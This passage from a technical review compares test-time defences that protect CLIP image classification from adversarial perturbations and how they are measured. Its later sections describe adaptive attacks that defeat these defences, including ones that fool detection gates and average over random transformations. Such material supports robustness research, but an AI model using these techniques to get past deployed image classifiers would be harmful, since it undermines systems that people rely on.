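| R-TPT | 66.4 | 43.7 |

The methods that combine the views protect the model against attack, but TPT does not, although it does as well as the others on natural shift. Adjusting the prompt moves the boundary between classes slightly, but the attack has moved the image's embedding much further, and TPT still classifies the attacked original.

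Sheng and colleagues switched the parts of R-TPT on and off, and this ablation confirms that averaging matters most. On ImageNet and its four variants, with the ResNet-50 encoder and an attack budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy was 0.3% for CLIP, 29.5% for plain averaging and 35.4% for the complete method. Plain averaging provided about five-sixths of the gain. The weighting and tuning added the rest and raised clean accuracy from 42.7% to 47.1%. The ablation didn't test weighted averaging with TPT's agreement term kept, so it doesn't show how much dropping the term helped.

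In the ATAC paper, Su and Balogh found a much larger gap between plain averaging and R-TPT. They tested ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets against ten steps of PGD at 4/255. A plain average of nine views reached a robust accuracy of 8.63%, while R-TPT with 64 views reached 33.05%. The number and kind of views probably account for much of this gap, because a plain average of 64 views came much closer to R-TPT in Sheng and colleagues' tests.

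R-TPT's 33.05% is also higher than the 22% to 26% that encoders adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet reached on similar datasets at the same budget, but only the attacks on those encoders took the defence into account, by using the fine-tuned weights. Sheng and colleagues' supplementary results allow a more even comparison with FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. FARE's robust accuracy in those results is only about 2 points below its clean accuracy, which suggests that the attacks were computed on ordinary CLIP and the same images were then shown to FARE. Without the aircraft dataset, FARE averages 44.7% robust and 46.9% clean accuracy, while R-TPT averages 39.1% and 62.5%. FARE is therefore more robust against an attacker who ignores both defences, but R-TPT is far more accurate on clean images.

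A user can also combine test-time methods with an adversarially trained encoder. In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied several such methods to a FARE encoder. Average robust accuracy on eight datasets rose from 23.3% to 39.9% with plain averaging and 40.0% with R-TPT, while clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. The attack budget is uncertain because the text gives it as 4 and the tables as 1.

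The strongest attack against undefended CLIP is not necessarily the strongest against a model that averages predictions over altered copies. Kim and Um tested R-TPT with 15 altered views on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. R-TPT's robust accuracy was 69.3% under PGD and 73.6% under AutoAttack, but 66.5% under DI²-FGSM. DI²-FGSM, which needs no knowledge of R-TPT, randomly resizes and pads the image while computing its gradients, so its perturbations are more likely to still work after the image is cropped.

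### Choosing and weighting the views

The kind of alteration matters as well as the number of views. The paper on AGC, a method that corrects an attacked image's embedding, reports a robust accuracy of 40.0% on eight datasets for averaging over 32 views with perspective distortion, compared with 35.3% for R-TPT. Perspective distortion makes a picture look as if it was taken from an angle. It shifts nearly every pixel by a different amount and resamples the image, so it probably disrupts the perturbation more than a mild colour change would. Zhu and colleagues make the same argument for crops and flips.

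The RITA paper's results also hint that the views matter more than the rest of the method. With ViT-B/16, a plain average of 64 views made by cropping, resizing and flipping scored 51.6% under attack, slightly more than R-TPT's 50.5%. RITA, which compares the whole set of view embeddings with several prompts per class and reuses confident views from earlier images, scored 52.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the views, because RITA's prompts also use class descriptions from a language model and the paper doesn't say whether the plain average does. The paper also reports a robust accuracy of 39.3% for TPT, where Sheng and colleagues found almost none, so the two papers must have used different setups for TPT or the attack.

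SS-TPT tries to get more out of fewer views by scoring each one in two ways. Stability is high if the model's prediction barely changes when the software alters the view again, slightly. Suitability is high if the view's embedding lies close to those of the other views, much like reliability in R-TPT. The method combines the scores into weights $w_j$ and uses them in the final vote. It also restores the agreement term that R-TPT had dropped, but compares each view with a weighted average of the others:

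$$\text{KL}\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j \ne i} w_j}\right)$$

In the example, the two crops would then move towards each other and barely towards the attacked original. With 15 altered views, the ResNet-50 encoder and a budget of 1/255, SS-TPT averaged 46.8% robust accuracy over ten datasets, against 40.4% for R-TPT and 34.2% for a plain average.

Most of the improvement comes from the weighted vote. SS-TPT without its additions reached 40.8%. Adding the guided agreement term raised this to 42.0%, and adding the weighted vote instead raised it to 45.5%. Kim and Um acknowledge that both scores have a weakness, because several corrupted views will receive high weights if they resemble each other and give steady predictions.

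With a single altered view, accuracy falls to 3.2% for plain averaging and 10.1% for R-TPT, while SS-TPT keeps 25.8%. One altered copy can't override a confident prediction on the original image by itself, so the result depends almost entirely on how the two predictions are weighted.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, start the tuning from prompts already adversarially trained on ImageNet. These prompts add adjustable vectors to the image encoder's input as well as the text. TAPT makes 64 views, keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy and minimises TPT's full objective, including the agreement term. A second loss pulls the average and spread of the views' embeddings towards values stored in advance from ImageNet. In the best version, with ViT-B/16, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 17.2% with the pre-trained prompts alone to 53.8%. Tuning with the agreement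 term evidently does not always fail under attack, though TAPT differs from TPT in too many ways to show why.

TAPT also shows why these methods usually reset the prompt after every image. Resetting it only every 32 images raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.92% to 51.62%, but lowered the average on ten other datasets from 47.85% to 44.50%. Without any resets, robust accuracy fell to 0.48% on ImageNet and 3.79% on the others. Carrying the prompt over would also let an attacker corrupt it with one image and harm predictions on later ones.

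### The cost of many views

Su and Balogh found that R-TPT took about 250 times as long as plain CLIP, at about 916 seconds per 1,000 images compared with 3.6. Kim and Um found that it took only about four times as long on Caltech101, at 1.67 seconds per image compared with 0.43, probably because they processed one image at a time. CLIP can normally process many images together, but R-TPT needs a separate prompt for each image. The slowdown therefore matters most to users with large collections of images.

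Making and encoding the views takes much of the time. In Kim and Um's test, a plain average over the same number of views took 1.38 seconds, so tuning and weighting added only about 0.3 seconds. SS-TPT took 0.74 seconds with 15 altered views, and its robust accuracy was 81.0%, slightly higher than R-TPT's 79.8% with 63 views. TAPT's tuning added 0.095 to 0.166 seconds per image, depending on where it placed the adjustable vectors.

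It is less clear how much protection a user loses by using fewer views. When Sheng and colleagues went from 64 views to 16 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the time per image fell from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds and robust accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. But with ResNet-50 on the same dataset, R-TPT scored 50.9% in their tests with 64 views and 40.5% in Kim and Um's tests with 16. The encoder may explain the larger gap, or Kim and Um may have reproduced the method imperfectly. Adding views also stops helping at some point. On a dataset of textures, RITA's robust accuracy was highest with 96 views and slightly lower with 128.

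### Counterattacks and the length of the attack

Test-time counterattack (TTC) is a faster alternative that later papers often use for comparison. Xing and colleagues introduced it in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. It needs no altered views or tuning. Instead, the user perturbs the image a second time, to move its embedding as far as possible from where it is now:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{TTC}}} \left\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\right\|_2$$

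The reasoning is that an attacked image's embedding is in the wrong place, so moving it almost anywhere else would help. This doesn't hold for a clean image, so TTC first adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. Xing and colleagues found that small noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, which they call "false stability". If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC treats the image as clean and keeps only the noise. Otherwise it takes two PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 and averages the noise and the results of both steps, with about 87% of the weight on the second.

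SS-TPT seems to assume the opposite, that attacked images are unstable, since it gives them a low stability score. Both can be true because the two methods test stability differently. TTC uses faint noise, which changes each pixel only a little, while SS-TPT's slight alterations include shifts and blur, which affect neighbouring pixels together. Xing and colleagues also found that attacked images become unstable under stronger noise.

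TTC takes only slightly longer than plain CLIP but gives much less protection than a large vote. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), it took 0.49 seconds per image, and its robust accuracy averaged 13.7% over ten datasets. Its protection also seems to depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On Caltech101, TTC scored 78.8% against a single PGD step at 1/255 and 26.3% against 100 steps at 4/255. Kim and Um's own method, MAC, counterattacks several altered views and averages the scores. It reached 82.0% and 80.6% in the same two tests.

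The drop in that comparison can't be attributed to the longer attack alone, because the budget also quadrupled. A longer attack could still plausibly defeat TTC by pushing the embedding so far into the wrong class that TTC's two steps can't bring it back. Published scores for TTC on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, include 24.64% under a ten-step attack and 11.8% under a 100-step attack. These figures come from different papers, so differences in the encoder or in TTC's settings could account for some or all of the gap.

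## Correcting embeddings at test time

Three newer methods, ATAC, DBD and AGC, measure the direction from an image's embedding to the embeddings of its altered copies, then move the image's embedding that way, often well past those of the copies. Averaging can move it only as far as the copies' average, and a counterattack moves it without regard to where it should end up. Under the usual attack, all three methods have far higher reported robust accuracy than any vote, and their reported accuracy is higher than on unattacked images.

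### Why the views of an attacked image move together

When a clean image is altered in several ways, its embedding moves in scattered directions, but an attacked image's embedding moves in roughly the same direction each time. Su and Balogh, who developed ATAC, observed this, as did Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, which introduced DBD.

A simple model suggests why. Let $c$ be the embedding of the clean photograph and $a$ the shift that the attack adds to it. Rotating or cropping the attacked image disrupts the perturbation, so only a share $r$ of the shift survives. The alteration also adds a small shift of its own, $e_i$. The embedding therefore moves by

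$$(c + ra + e_i) - (c + a) = -(1-r)\,a + e_i$$

The first term points opposite to the attack and is the same for every view. For a clean image, $a$ is zero, so only the scattered shifts $e_i$ remain. In a real encoder, the effects don't simply add, and $r$ varies between views.

Liu and colleagues checked the direction on five datasets by comparing it with the direction from the attacked image's embedding to the clean image's. The average cosine similarity was between 0.939 and 0.957.

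This works only if the alterations disrupt the perturbation. ATAC uses a horizontal flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. In a test on five datasets, these alterations gave a robust accuracy of 76.63%, while random colour changes gave 2.74%. Su and Balogh suggest that colour changes shift CLIP's embeddings too much. It may matter more that colour changes leave every pixel in place, so the perturbation stays lined up with the image patches and most of the attack survives.

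Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, compared alterations by their effect on the classification margin. For an image embedding $z$ with right class $y$ and prompt embeddings $t_j$, all of length 1, the margin is

$$m_y(z) = z \cdot t_y - \max_{j \ne y} z \cdot t_j$$

The margin is positive when CLIP is right and negative when CLIP is wrong. The augmentations that raised the margin fastest as the embedding began to move towards the augmented view also gave the highest robust accuracy. Perspective distortion performed best, so it is the only augmentation AGC uses.

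### The direction, the score and the step

DBD makes 31 altered copies of each image with crops, flips, noise, filters, JPEG compression and a reduced number of colour levels. It keeps the $k = 16$ views with the lowest entropy. Write $f_0$ for the original image's embedding and $f_i$ for a view's. The average shift, its direction and the score for how well the views agree are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - f_0), \qquad d_{\text{def}} = \frac{\bar d}{\|\bar d\|}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos(f_i - f_0,\, d_{\text{def}})$$

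The score is 1 if all the shifts point in the same direction. Unrelated directions don't score 0, because each shift is part of the average it is compared with. Sixteen equally long shifts at right angles to each other would score 0.25, and five would score 0.45. Clean images often score much higher than that, so their views are scattered only in comparison with those of attacked images. In ATAC, which uses a similar score, clean accuracy became extremely low with thresholds of 0.7 or less, so many clean images must score above 0.7.

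DBD treats an image as attacked if its score exceeds 0.8, and corrects the embedding accordingly:

$$\hat f = \begin{cases} f_0 + \bar d & \text{if } S \le 0.8 \\ f_0 + 2.5\,\bar d & \text{if } S > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the average of the selected views, and the lower line continues past it in the same direction. In the simple model, a step of 2.5 cancels the attack exactly if the alterations have removed 40% of it. The table shows how the longer step affects accuracy, in per cent, averaged over 15 datasets and three combinations of encoder and attack.

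| Correction | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| Average view for every image | 61.5 | 34.8 |
| Step of 2.5 for every image | 58.9 | 92.1 |
| Step of 2.5 only above the threshold | 61.2 | 91.7 |

ATAC uses a threshold of 0.85 and a step of 7, and leaves embeddings that score below the threshold unchanged. Its paper defines each shift as the original's embedding minus the view's, then adds seven times the average shift. Taken literally, this would push the embedding away from the views and further in the direction of the attack. The sign is probably a misprint, since it contradicts both the paper's results and its description of a "recovery direction". The formulas here follow DBD's convention, which has the opposite sign and gives the same score.

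AGC has no threshold. It averages the embeddings of 32 distorted copies into an anchor and measures the angle $\theta$ between the anchor and the original's embedding. It then turns the original's embedding towards the anchor by $\beta\theta$, where $\beta$ lies between 0.45 and 2.25. The turn is larger when the copies are farther from the original and more similar to each other. If the copies' average cosine distance from the original is 0.1 and their average similarity to each other is 0.9, $\beta$ is about 0.67 and the embedding stops short of the anchor. If the distance is 0.5 and the similarity is the same, $\beta$ is about 1.37 and the embedding passes the anchor.

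None of these methods computes gradients, so they are fast. ATAC took about 18 seconds per 1,000 images in Su and Balogh's test, a fiftieth of the time R-TPT took.

### More accurate under attack than without one

The table gives percentage accuracies under PGD at 4/255, computed against CLIP alone. FGVC-Aircraft contains photographs of 100 types of aircraft.

| Method and encoder | Test set | Clean | Under attack |
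|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, ViT-B/32 | 13 datasets | 60.20 | 80.94 |
| ATAC, ViT-B/32 | FGVC-Aircraft | 19.65 | 50.02 |
| DBD, ViT-B/32 | 10 datasets | 64.1 | 91.3 |
| DBD, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-A | 32.9 | 95.3 |
| AGC, ViT-L/14 | 8 datasets | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| AGC, ViT-L/14 | FGVC-Aircraft | 30.5 | 77.7 |

DBD correctly labels almost all of ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, but only after they have been attacked. Averaging doesn't have this effect. A plain average over the same kind of views as AGC uses scored 17.8% on the attacked aircraft images.

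These results can't be robust accuracies under the strict definition, because the perturbations a model must withstand include leaving the image unaltered. An attacker who left alone every image that ATAC already misclassifies would hold its accuracy to 60.20% at most, and to 19.65% on the aircraft. The reported figures are higher because the attack helped ATAC classify some images correctly.

### How the attack reveals the label

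An untargeted attack normally uses the true label and lowers the image's similarity to that class, even when CLIP has already misclassified the image. Reversing the attack's direction therefore leads towards the right class, even if CLIP would not have chosen it on its own.

Suppose CLIP slightly prefers "Labrador" for a clean photograph of a golden retriever, so the correct label's margin over "Labrador" is −0.02. The embeddings of the photograph's altered copies scatter, so ATAC leaves the original embedding unchanged and the answer stays wrong. If an attacker who knows the true label then pushes the margin down to −0.32, an altered copy recovers on average 0.12 of that drop, and ATAC's correction multiplies this recovery by the length of the step.

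| Embedding | Margin | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | −0.02 | wrong |
| Attacked photograph | −0.32 | wrong |
| Average view (step of 1) | −0.20 | wrong |
| Step of 2.5 | −0.02 | wrong |
| Step of 7 | +0.52 | right |

A step of 2.5 restores the clean margin, because the views have recovered 40% of the damage. A step of 7 adds 0.84 and moves the embedding past its clean position, far into the right class. The calculation assumes that "Labrador" remains the closest wrong class throughout. Rescaling the corrected embedding to length 1 changes the size of the margin but not its sign. Any step above about 2.7 would give the right answer here, and Su and Balogh likewise found that the exact step length made little difference from 3 upwards.

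Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation. They separated the images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack from those it had misclassified. On five datasets, DBD correctly classified 97.83% to 99.61% of the attacked images in the correct group, as a good defence should, but also 84.60% to 95.83% of those CLIP had originally misclassified.

They also computed the attack from CLIP's own prediction on the clean image instead of the true label. In the example, the attack would then push the photograph away from "Labrador", and the correction would bring it back. The table gives average accuracies in per cent over six datasets with ViT-B/16. The averages in the first row come from the paper's results for each dataset.

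| Label used by the attack | CLIP | R-TPT | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.0 | 48.2 | 92.4 |
| CLIP's prediction | 2.9 | 51.3 | 66.8 |

CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets is 67.5%, so DBD restores accuracy almost exactly to that of the unattacked model. R-TPT, which votes over views, gains nothing from the true label. DBD's lead over R-TPT shrinks from 44 points to about 16.

Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbations encode information about the true decision boundary, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a perturbation encodes the label the attacker used to compute it. If that label is CLIP's wrong prediction, the correction restores the wrong prediction. Users can't use the effect to improve accuracy either, because they would need to know the correct label to compute the perturbation.

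DBD's results against other attacks are harder to interpret. On the same six datasets, it scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, only slightly above CLIP's clean accuracy. But Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.6 for these tests and doubled the step to 5 for a single-step attack. Someone using DBD wouldn't know which attack to expect, so they couldn't choose settings to suit it.

### ATAC with less help from the attacker

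Su and Balogh suspected that their method was exploiting the label, so they tested it against four versions of the attack. The first had a budget of 127.5/255, half the range of a pixel value, so it could push the image very far from its true class. The second stopped as soon as CLIP made an error. The third used no label and moved the embedding as far as possible from its original position. The fourth was targeted. The table gives the average accuracies on six datasets in per cent.

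| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 127.5/255 | 0.00 | 88.74 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 0.03 | 81.36 |
| Stopped at the first error | 0.03 | 54.13 |
| Without a label | 10.04 | 37.51 |
| Targeted | 0.21 | 35.44 |

Accuracy rises with the attack budget, though it normally falls. At a budget of 1/255, average accuracy on the same datasets was about 60%. A larger budget lets the attack move the embedding further from the true class, which makes the correction easier to estimate.

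The targeted attack more than halves ATAC's accuracy. It pushes the embedding towards a class the attacker chose. Reversing that push moves the embedding away from that class but doesn't identify the correct one.

ATAC's clean accuracy on these six datasets averages 58.1%, and the last three attacks bring its average below that. On one dataset, of textures, ATAC still scored higher when the attack stopped early (49.73%) than on clean images (38.46%), although Su and Balogh write that the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely. An attack that stops early still uses the true label for the steps it takes, so it can still reveal some information about that label.

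Su and Balogh stress that, without this help, ATAC is still comparable to rival defences and better in most cases. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compare ATAC under the harder attacks with rivals under the ordinary one. Across the six datasets, ATAC averages 35.4% under the targeted attack and R-TPT averages 32.6% under the ordinary one, and each method leads on three datasets. Running R-TPT under the same targeted attack would settle the comparison. DBD's test with CLIP's predictions put both methods under one attack, and it better supports the claim that correcting an embedding works better than voting, at least when the attacker ignores the defence.

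### Attacking only what CLIP gets right

In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others to the defence unaltered. This change to the test prevents attacks from repairing CLIP's mistakes and so inflating the measured accuracy. They call this inflation "label leakage" and describe it as a reporting artefact of defences that correct embeddings.

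Their method also addresses a weakness of fixed steps. A correction long enough for a strong attack goes too far on a weak one, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. ReACT-CLIP therefore adds faint noise and then stronger noise to each image, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. The relative increase is

$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}}(x) - d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)}$$

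where $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ are the two distances. This increase tends to be larger for stronger attacks. The method then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies into an anchor. The noise in these copies has a standard deviation of $0.03 + 0.042\,r(x)$, so a larger $r(x)$ gives an anchor further from the original. If faint noise moves an embedding by 0.2 and stronger noise by 0.5, $r(x)$ is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.093. The corrected embedding lies twice as far from the original as the anchor does, in the same direction.

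The correction applies only if $r(x)$ plus a measure of instability reaches 0.7. Instability is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions on the image and on a mildly altered copy, the same kind of measure as AugMix's consistency penalty. Among clean images that CLIP classifies correctly, adding the instability term raised the share that the method leaves unchanged from 74.22% to 95.44%.

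On 12 datasets with ViT-B/32, ReACT-CLIP averaged 65.38% accuracy on clean images, 61.04% under PGD at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255. Defend-CLIP, an earlier method with a fixed amount of noise, fell from 46.85% at 4/255 to 10.64% at 16/255. The ReACT-CLIP paper attributes the difference to choosing the noise for each image, but Defend-CLIP also takes a shorter step, 1.2 times the distance to the anchor. Running Defend-CLIP with a step of 2 would separate the two causes.

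This protocol removes the most misleading part of the label's influence, but not all of it. For a correctly classified image, CLIP's prediction is the true label, so an untargeted attack still indicates the direction back to the correct class. ATAC's results on targeted attacks suggest that some of these images would be harder to recover if the attacker aimed at a particular wrong class.

### When the attacker knows about the correction

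All the attacks so far ignore the defence. Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC, with full knowledge of its alterations, threshold and step. The "Lure" attack tries to trigger the correction and make it lead to a wrong class. It raises the loss on the corrected embedding $\hat f$ together with the agreement score $S$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\hat f, y) + S$$

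The "Avoid" attack raises the loss on the uncorrected embedding and lowers the score so that ATAC treats the image as clean. Since a threshold gives no useful gradient, both attacks replace it with a steep but smooth curve.

For comparison, Su and Balogh ran two adaptive attacks on the test-time counterattack (TTC). The table shows the average robust accuracies (%) they report for six datasets at 4/255. This set of six differs from the one in the label experiments.

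| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46 | 1.28 | 2.78 |
| ATAC | 76.67 | 7.21 | 24.25 |

Some of these averages are slightly wrong. Averaging the paper's results for the separate datasets gives 79.67%, 7.71% and 24.58% for ATAC, but the conclusions stay the same.

Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial and note that it exceeds TTC's. But an attacker can choose the stronger attack, so the relevant figure for ATAC is about 7%, and the Avoid result doesn't change that. Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 22% to 26% on similar datasets. The comparison with TTC is also uneven, because TTC's counterattack had a budget of 2/255 in the adaptive tests, half its budget under ordinary PGD.

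Even 7% may be too high, because the attacks ran for only ten steps. Their pseudocode also gives the average shift with the same reversed sign as the description of ATAC. If the attack's code used that sign and the defence's code used the other, the Lure attack was optimised against the wrong correction.

The paper also counts the attacker's extra computing time as an advantage. This is unlikely to deter attackers, because the Lure attack took only 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds against TTC.

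Liu and colleagues ran a longer adaptive attack on DBD, using Caltech101. Robust accuracy was 50.79% on a ResNet-50 with ten steps at 1/255, but fell to 1.29% on ViT-B/16 with 100 steps at 4/255. Undefended CLIP correctly classified 81.05% of the images from the longer attack, so DBD's correction caused the error in most cases.

About 81% of those images still scored above DBD's threshold of 0.8. Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks remain detectable, even though the correction now leads to the wrong class. A system could refuse to classify images with high scores instead of correcting them. However, unlike the Avoid attack on ATAC, their attack was not designed to lower the score. An attacker would have good reason to try this if the system refused suspicious images.

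## Attacks designed against test-time defences

Most of the high scores for voting and correction come from attacks designed against CLIP alone. At test time, premise 3 becomes the claim that random alterations which undo such attacks also protect against an attacker who has planned for them. This claim did not hold for ATAC, whose accuracy fell from more than three-quarters to less than a tenth against such an attacker. It has also not held for many earlier defences for image classifiers.

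### How random alterations hide a weakness

An attack such as PGD uses a gradient to find changes to the image that increase the model's error. Test-time defences often make that gradient unreliable or unusable. Rounding pixel values leaves no usable gradient, random crops give a different one on every run, and a defence that runs many optimisation steps can make the gradient vanish. Researchers call these obfuscated gradients. When they cause an attack to fail, a perturbation that fools the model may still exist within the allowed size limit.

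Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew attention to the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a number of published defences. Two of their techniques remain in common use. One replaces an operation that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation while the attack computes its direction. The other averages over the defence's random choices, so that the attacker looks for

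$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L\left(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\right)\right]$$

The attacker maximises the model's average loss over random alterations, the same kind of average that training with random augmentation minimises. The attacker needs to know only roughly which alterations the software draws from, not which one it will draw.

The linear classifier used earlier to compare noise with attacks shows how much this can matter. It has 150,528 inputs with weights of +0.001 or −0.001, and it scores the golden retriever photograph 0.3. Without a defence, an attacker can bring the score to zero by changing each value by about half of 1/255. Suppose a defence averages the scores of 16 differently shifted copies of the image. Suppose also that every shifted copy of the clean photograph still scores 0.3, and that each shift lines the pixels up with an unrelated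 pattern of weights.

The old perturbation now mostly cancels out. It would have to be about 197/255 to move the score of even one copy by 0.3 in a typical case. But an attacker who averages over the shifts can work with the average of the 16 weights that each pixel meets. That average is typically about 0.196 times as large as a single weight, so the attack lowers the score by

$$\epsilon \times 150{,}528 \times 0.000196 \approx 29.6\,\epsilon$$

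and a change of 2.6/255 is enough. A test with the old attack would suggest that the defence had raised the necessary budget almost 400-fold, when it had raised it about fivefold. With 64 shifts, the true factor would be about ten. Real networks aren't linear and their patterns aren't unrelated, so the numbers would differ, but the example shows that random alterations can give some real protection and a much larger illusion of it.

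### Nine defences tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) was the most thorough study of this problem before the CLIP defences appeared. It re-examined nine adaptive defences for image classifiers, meaning defences that adjust the image or the model to each input. The attacker knew the whole procedure and all the weights, but not the random numbers the defence would draw.

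The table covers the five defences most similar to those used for CLIP. It gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

| What the defence does | Originally reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the image until two altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
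| Adjusts the image with a contrastive loss on altered copies | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Perturbs the image to weaken wrong predictions | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Perturbs the image to strengthen the current prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Adds noise, removes it and averages ten predictions | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The fourth defence is the clearest case of an obfuscated gradient. It makes the classifier more confident in whichever class it already prefers, so it can't change any answers, apart from rounding errors. The extra 12.6 points appeared because attacks that rely on the classifier's confidence failed when that confidence was almost always high. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was the same with and without the defence.

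Across all nine defences, Croce and colleagues found no significant improvement over classifiers without a test-time defence. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier weaker, and the nine took between 2 and 518 times as long as the classifier alone. However, the defence in the last row of the table kept 33.7% accuracy under attack with a classifier that had no robustness of its own. This is less than adversarial training achieves, but it is still a gain, and undefended CLIP also starts from about zero.

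The study also found that AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if the classifier already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. Someone who attacks a robust classifier and passes the results to a defence is therefore testing the defence mostly on clean images. For the second defence in the table, this made AutoAttack look weaker than an older attack.

The same default may explain why DBD scored far lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, with accuracy roughly equal to CLIP's on clean images. If Liu and colleagues kept the default, AutoAttack did not perturb the images that CLIP already misclassified, so DBD had no perturbation from which to recover their correct labels.

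Croce and colleagues recommend that later evaluations include perturbations computed on the classifier alone, even those that failed to fool it, and attacks that only query the system. They also recommend attacking the complete defence, using approximations where gradients fail and averages where the defence is random, and designing an attack for the particular defence. If that attack does less damage than a general one, it is probably poorly designed.

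### The measurement that many CLIP defences share

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a 2026 ICML paper, makes a similar criticism of defences for CLIP. It reports that six recent methods fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their published robustness is substantially overestimated. It attributes the failures to a shared assumption that some measurement will differ between clean and attacked images. Each defence uses its measurement to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction.

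This design, often called a gate, is common. The table lists some examples, which need not be the six that the paper broke.

| Defence | Measurement | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | How far faint noise moves the embedding | Small movement |
| Drift gating | How far strong noise moves the embedding | Large movement |
| CSR | Similarity of the embeddings before and after blurring | Low similarity |
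| ATAC and DBD | Agreement between the directions in which views move | High agreement |

A gate is useful because it avoids correcting clean images unnecessarily. In *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), adding drift gating to existing defences raised the average of clean and robust accuracy on eight datasets from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT.

The apparent contradiction between the first two rows of the table reflects the reversal between faint and strong noise that Xing and colleagues had noticed. Malik and colleagues found the same reversal with several kinds of noise, geometric and colour changes, and at budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They suggest that an attack pushes the embedding into a small region from which strong noise can dislodge it but faint noise can't.

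In adversarially trained models, however, the difference between clean and attacked images largely disappeared. The measurement therefore seems to detect how ordinary attacks behave in a fragile encoder, and attackers can change that behaviour if they have a reason to. The gate is also a single point of failure, because CLIP processes an attacked image without any defence if the gate passes it as clean.

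The best counter-argument is that having to pass the gate makes an attack harder. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CSR, found that attacks on CLIP rely on fine detail, which blurring removes. An attack confined to the coarse parts of the image needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a fine-grained attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves. CLIP would therefore be much harder to fool if attackers had to avoid fine detail entirely. But to pass CSR's gate, the blurred and unblurred embeddings only need to be similar enough to clear a threshold. The experiment doesn't show how much harder an attack becomes when it has to meet that requirement.

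*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* proposes an attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), that makes attacked images vary more widely, so that they no longer show the assumed difference from clean images. It doesn't need full gradients through the defence, and an attacker can add it to existing methods. This weakens the argument that adaptive attacks take too much computing time to be a practical threat. On 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of defence. These defences may still give some protection, as the noise-removing defence for CIFAR-10 did.

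### What the attacker knows

Many designers of CLIP defences would object that these attacks assume the attacker knows too much. Sheng and colleagues, who proposed R-TPT, and Liu and colleagues both assume an attacker who has CLIP's public weights but doesn't know about the defence.

The assumption is reasonable for attacks that aren't aimed at a particular system. Someone might alter a picture to fool CLIP, post it online and hope that search engines or filters built on CLIP mislabel it. They don't know which defences those systems use and may never learn whether the attack worked.

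Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence is much less reasonable when the attacker has a particular target and time to study it. The code for DBD and CSR is public, so an attacker can guess that a company uses one of them and prepare for it. An attacker who can submit many images can also learn from the answers. Attackers don't always need to know the exact defence, as DI²-FGSM's results against R-TPT showed. Since most of these defences use the same few crops, flips, blurs and kinds of noise, an attack averaged over all of these transformations might work against several defences at once.

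A high score against an uninformed attacker therefore shows that perturbations made for undefended CLIP lose their effect in the defended system. Some users may face mostly attacks of this kind. But the score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a paper reports results for both informed and uninformed attackers, users can choose the figure that fits their situation.

Croce and colleagues make a more useful distinction between the procedure, which the attacker knows, and the random draw, which stays secret even if the defence's code is public. How much this secrecy helps depends partly on how many times the attacker can try. If a perturbed image fails against 90% of draws and the system makes a new draw each time, an attacker who submits the image five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

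### SmoothShift and the secret draw

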